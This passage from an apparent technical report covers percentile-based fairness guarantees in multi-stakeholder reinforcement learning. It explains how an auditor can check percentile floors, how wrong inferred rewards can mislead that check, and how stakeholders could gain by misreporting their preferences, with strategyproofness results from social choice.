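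Counting over K* gave higher Nash welfare but slightly less equal returns. If the margins in the summary are standard errors, as they were in 2024, both differences are between two and three standard errors. Everyone except the person with the lowest return got more than under the original method. That exception matters because the rule is intended to protect the worst-off, and the averages don't show it. The abstract of *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* describes the new method's fairness guarantees as "competitive" with those of earlier work, which fits these results.

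The utilitarian and egalitarian figures in the summary match the 2024 figures to the last digit, so the researchers apparently copied them. The comparison between the two max-quantile methods doesn't depend on those figures. Ranking both methods' policies against the same reference set would make that comparison clearer.

No test of a percentile floor with real people or a language model has turned up. In the closest experiment, by Chooi and colleagues, a language model ranked statements on behalf of 100 invented personas. The researchers also ran the standard voting rules on PrefLib, a library of real ranking data, where the Borda count again came closest to the proportional veto core and plurality voting was again furthest from it. Both tests concern protection for groups. But each persona ranked all 100 statements, so researchers could use those rankings to find the statement whose lowest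 percentile across the personas is highest.

### Auditing a percentile

Suppose a developer claims that a system puts ten people at or above their 50th percentiles. An auditor can check this by drawing new policies from the published reference distribution and calculating each person's return under each policy. The auditor then estimates a person's percentile as the share of these policies that are no better for that person than the system's own policy.

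The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error. With m independent draws, the probability that one person's estimated return distribution is off by more than ε at any point is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that this happens for at least one of n people is at most n times as large, which is known as a union bound. To keep that probability below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²).

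For ten people, a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives about 7,500 policies. The same policies serve for everyone.

| People | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 | 13,200 | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 21,900 | 87,500 |

Adding people barely changes the required sample size, but halving the margin quadruples it. Chooi and colleagues prove that finding a statement in the veto core takes a similar number of samples. Suppose two statements have shares just above and just below one half in the distribution that generates them, and half the population prefers each. The core depends on which share is larger, so finding it is like determining which side a slightly biased coin favors. That takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, whatever the method. An auditor deciding whether a policy is at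 someone's 49th or 51st percentile faces the same problem.

The formula requires more policies than necessary at high and low percentiles, where counts vary less. The standard error for one person is √(q(1 − q)/m). With 7,500 policies, this is 0.6 points at the median and 0.04 points at the 99.9th percentile. An auditor confirming a claim of 99.9% therefore needs fewer than the three million policies that the formula would require for a margin of 0.1 points.

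The inequality covers the whole return distribution, so in principle the auditor could reuse the developer's sample, even though the developer chose the policy after seeing it. Drawing a new sample protects against mistakes in how the developer drew the first one and allows a simple check of fitted curves such as those in the warehouse experiment. A random policy is equally likely to be at any percentile, so if a curve is right and ties are rare, it should place about 10% of the new policies in each tenth of the ranking. If it places only 3% in the top tenth, the developer's floors are wrong at that end.

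The draws have to be independent. If 7,500 policies from a random walk carry only as much information as 750 independent ones, the margin is 6.3 points instead of 2.

Errors in measuring returns also affect the result. Hana wants the same action in each of 300 states, and her returns from random policies have a standard deviation of 1/60. If the auditor estimates each reference policy's return from 900 independent decisions, the measurement error also has a standard deviation of about 1/60, which makes the reference policies look more varied than they are. Even if the auditor knows the system's own return exactly, a policy at Hana's 2nd percentile will appear to be at about her 8th. This kind of noise moves percentile estimates toward the middle, so the worst outcomes look less bad than they are.

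### When the rewards are wrong

The most serious problem is that the audit uses the same inferred rewards as the developer. If those rewards are wrong for a stakeholder, the audit can confirm that this person gets the guaranteed minimum when they don't, and a larger sample can't fix the error.

Suppose Ana always picks A when she can, and the developer infers that she wants nothing else. She actually values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0. Ben wants only B, so the max-quantile rule divides the time evenly between A and B. An audit using the inferred rewards puts both people at the 75th percentile, plus or minus two points. But most lotteries include a fair amount of C, which Ana likes almost as much as A. The lotteries that are no better for her than the even split fill only 0.5²/0.9, or about 28%, of the triangle of possible lotteries, so she is at her 28th percentile. With her true rewards,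 the rule would have given her A 69% of the time.

If the developer knows only that Ana's value for C is between 0 and 0.9, the possible percentiles run from 28% to 75%. The auditor should report that range, because a two-point margin covers only sampling error. More generally, an auditor can recalculate the percentile under many reward functions that fit the person's behavior, then report the lowest result.

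In a large system, errors unrelated to other people's wishes partly average out. Suppose returns are roughly normally distributed, and a person's inferred and true returns correlate at 0.5 across the reference policies. A policy at the inferred 99.9th percentile would then typically be at about the true 94th, and one at the inferred 88th would be at about the true 72nd. Ana's case is worse because the error concerns what the system gives up to satisfy Ben.

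The experiments don't address this risk, because the simulated system has everyone's true reward function.

An auditor can bypass inferred rewards by asking people to compare the system's policy with random reference policies. The share of comparisons in which a person finds the system's policy at least as good estimates their percentile. If ten people each made 100 comparisons, all ten estimates would be within 17 points of the true percentiles, with 95% confidence. That margin is wide, but small enough to expose the error about Ana.

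Chooi and colleagues suggest that comparing two options may be the easiest kind of question for voters. But comparing two complete policies is harder than comparing two short texts, and mistakes bias the estimated percentile toward the 50th. Someone at the 90th percentile who answers wrongly 10% of the time will appear to be at the 82nd.

The audit takes other things for granted too:

- If the developer's transition probabilities are wrong, or the environment changes, the calculated returns will be wrong for both the system and the reference policies.
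- When one reward function represents a whole group, the percentile describes the group's average preferences, and some members may be far below it.
- Anyone the developer left out of the list of stakeholders has no floor to check.
- A return is an average, so a policy can pass while still giving someone an occasional disaster.

### Gaining by lying

Ana and Ben each get their favorite action half the time if both report truthfully. Ben can do better by claiming to hate A and to like C almost as much as B. If he claims that C is worth m to him, on a scale where B is worth 1 and A is worth 0, the max-quantile rule gives these results:

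| Value Ben claims for C | Time on B | Ben's true percentile | Ana's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 68.8% | 90% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 70.5% | 91% | 50% |

As m approaches 1, Ben's reported preferences become those of Dov, who dislikes only A. The even split then looks bad for Ben because half of it goes to A, so the rule compensates him. Ana doesn't care whether the remaining time goes to B or C, and Ben claims to prefer B slightly, so he gets B about 71% of the time. An audit based on the reports would show both of them at about the 50th percentile and find nothing wrong.

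With two people, some policy always puts both at the 50th percentile or higher, whatever they report, so Ben can't push Ana below that. In a larger group, an honest person is always at the 1/e level (about 37%) or above when the reference distribution is uniform over the polytope, because the proof covers every possible set of reported preferences. Other people's lies can lower an honest person's outcome to that level, but no further.

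The lie is also risky for Ben. Suppose the other person is Cleo, who wants only C. If Ben claims to value C at 0.99, C looks like an easy compromise, so the rule chooses it 91% of the time. Ben gets B only 9% of the time, which puts him at his 17th percentile. Telling the truth would have put him at his 75th.

If Ana and Ben both lie this way, the result is worse. Each claims to value C at 0.99 and the other's favorite at 0, so "always C" appears to put both at the 99th percentile. The rule chooses it, and neither gets anything they want. The rule can't avoid this, because two people who really value C that much would submit the same reports, and "always C" would be an excellent choice for them.

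### What honesty secures

Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, suggest treating a fair share as a contract. A person reports their preferences, and the contract entitles them to an outcome worth at least a certain amount according to that report. Whoever makes the allocation may choose any outcome that meets this condition, so a cautious person judges the contract by the worst outcome it allows.

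Quantile shares are self-maximizing, as Babichenko and colleagues point out, so reporting honestly makes a stakeholder's worst acceptable outcome as good as possible. In the triangle of lotteries over A, B and C, a median floor lets Ben reject half of all lotteries, whatever he reports. If he tells the truth, he rejects the half he likes least, and every remaining lottery gives him B at least 29.3% of the time. If he claims to hate A and to be nearly indifferent between B and C, he uses his rejections on lotteries with a lot of A. "Always C" is then acceptable, and he could end up with nothing. With any other false report, he also rejects some lotteries that are better than his honest floor and keeps some that are no better.

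This argument holds only if the developer fixed the floor in advance, such as at the median, and reports can't change the reference distribution. It doesn't cover the max-quantile rule, which searches for the highest common floor. Under that rule, Ben's lie lowers the reported level from 75% to about 50%. The argument also doesn't cover K*, because a person's report can change the set itself.

Percentile guarantees aren't the only self-maximizing ones. Suppose the contract promises Ben a normalized return of at least r. Whatever he reports, a policy that follows his reported favorite a fraction r of the time, and his true worst policy otherwise, satisfies the contract. His true return from it is at most r, which he could have secured by being honest. For indivisible goods, Babaioff and Feige prove that every share that can always be given to everyone has a self-maximizing version that can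 also always be given to everyone and never promises anyone less.

A procedure can guarantee a self-maximizing share and still reward lying. Babaioff and Feige give an example in which each of n people is entitled to a bundle worth at least as much to them as their nth-favorite item. One way to meet this promise is for everyone except the last person to pick one item in turn, with the last person taking whatever remains. Nobody can gain by lying under this procedure. Taking turns until the items run out also meets the promise, but someone can gain by claiming to prefer an item that others want, then collecting their real favorite later if nobody else wants it.

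### Removing the incentive to lie

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers procedures that don't use chance, let people rank the options in any order, and can select any of at least three options. Such a procedure is strategyproof only if it always picks the same person's favorite option. The theorem doesn't apply directly to policies in the polytope, where preferences are linear and lotteries are available, but Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds there.

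Lotteries allow one fairer strategyproof method, random dictatorship, which here means following the favorite policy of a randomly chosen person. Ana and Ben would each get their favorite half the time, as they do under the max-quantile rule when they are honest. But random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favorite. If both really valued C at 0.9, it would still pick A or B at random and give each person an average return of 0.5, while the max-quantile rule would give each 0.9.

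*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable in a related setting, where k people compare outputs to train a system. No strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible average welfare, or 10% with ten people. Random dictatorship reaches this limit when no return is negative.

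Existing methods aren't strategyproof either. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest person can cause a method that maximizes a cautious estimate of total welfare to produce an almost worthless policy. In their example, that person steers the system toward what they really want by claiming to care strongly about a feature that is irrelevant to everyone, including themselves.

The proposed method estimates each person's reward weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to account for the remaining uncertainty. The incentive to lie shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, provided the data cover the possible policies well. The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. This isn't true of a lottery over A, B and C, where making one action more likely makes another less likely. The method also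 doesn't guarantee each person a minimum outcome. With two people like Ana and one like Ben, the median weights favor only A, so Ben gets nothing.

Alamdari and colleagues expect lying to be difficult in practice when the developer infers rewards from behavior, because a person would have to act out the false preferences. Suppose the developer assumes Boltzmann choices with β = 5. An honest Ben picks B about 99% of the time. To pass as someone who values C at 0.99, he would have to pick B only 51% of the time and C almost as often, so he would give up nearly half of what he wants for as long as the developer was watching. If the developer uses a questionnaire instead, Ben can tell the same lie without giving up anything.
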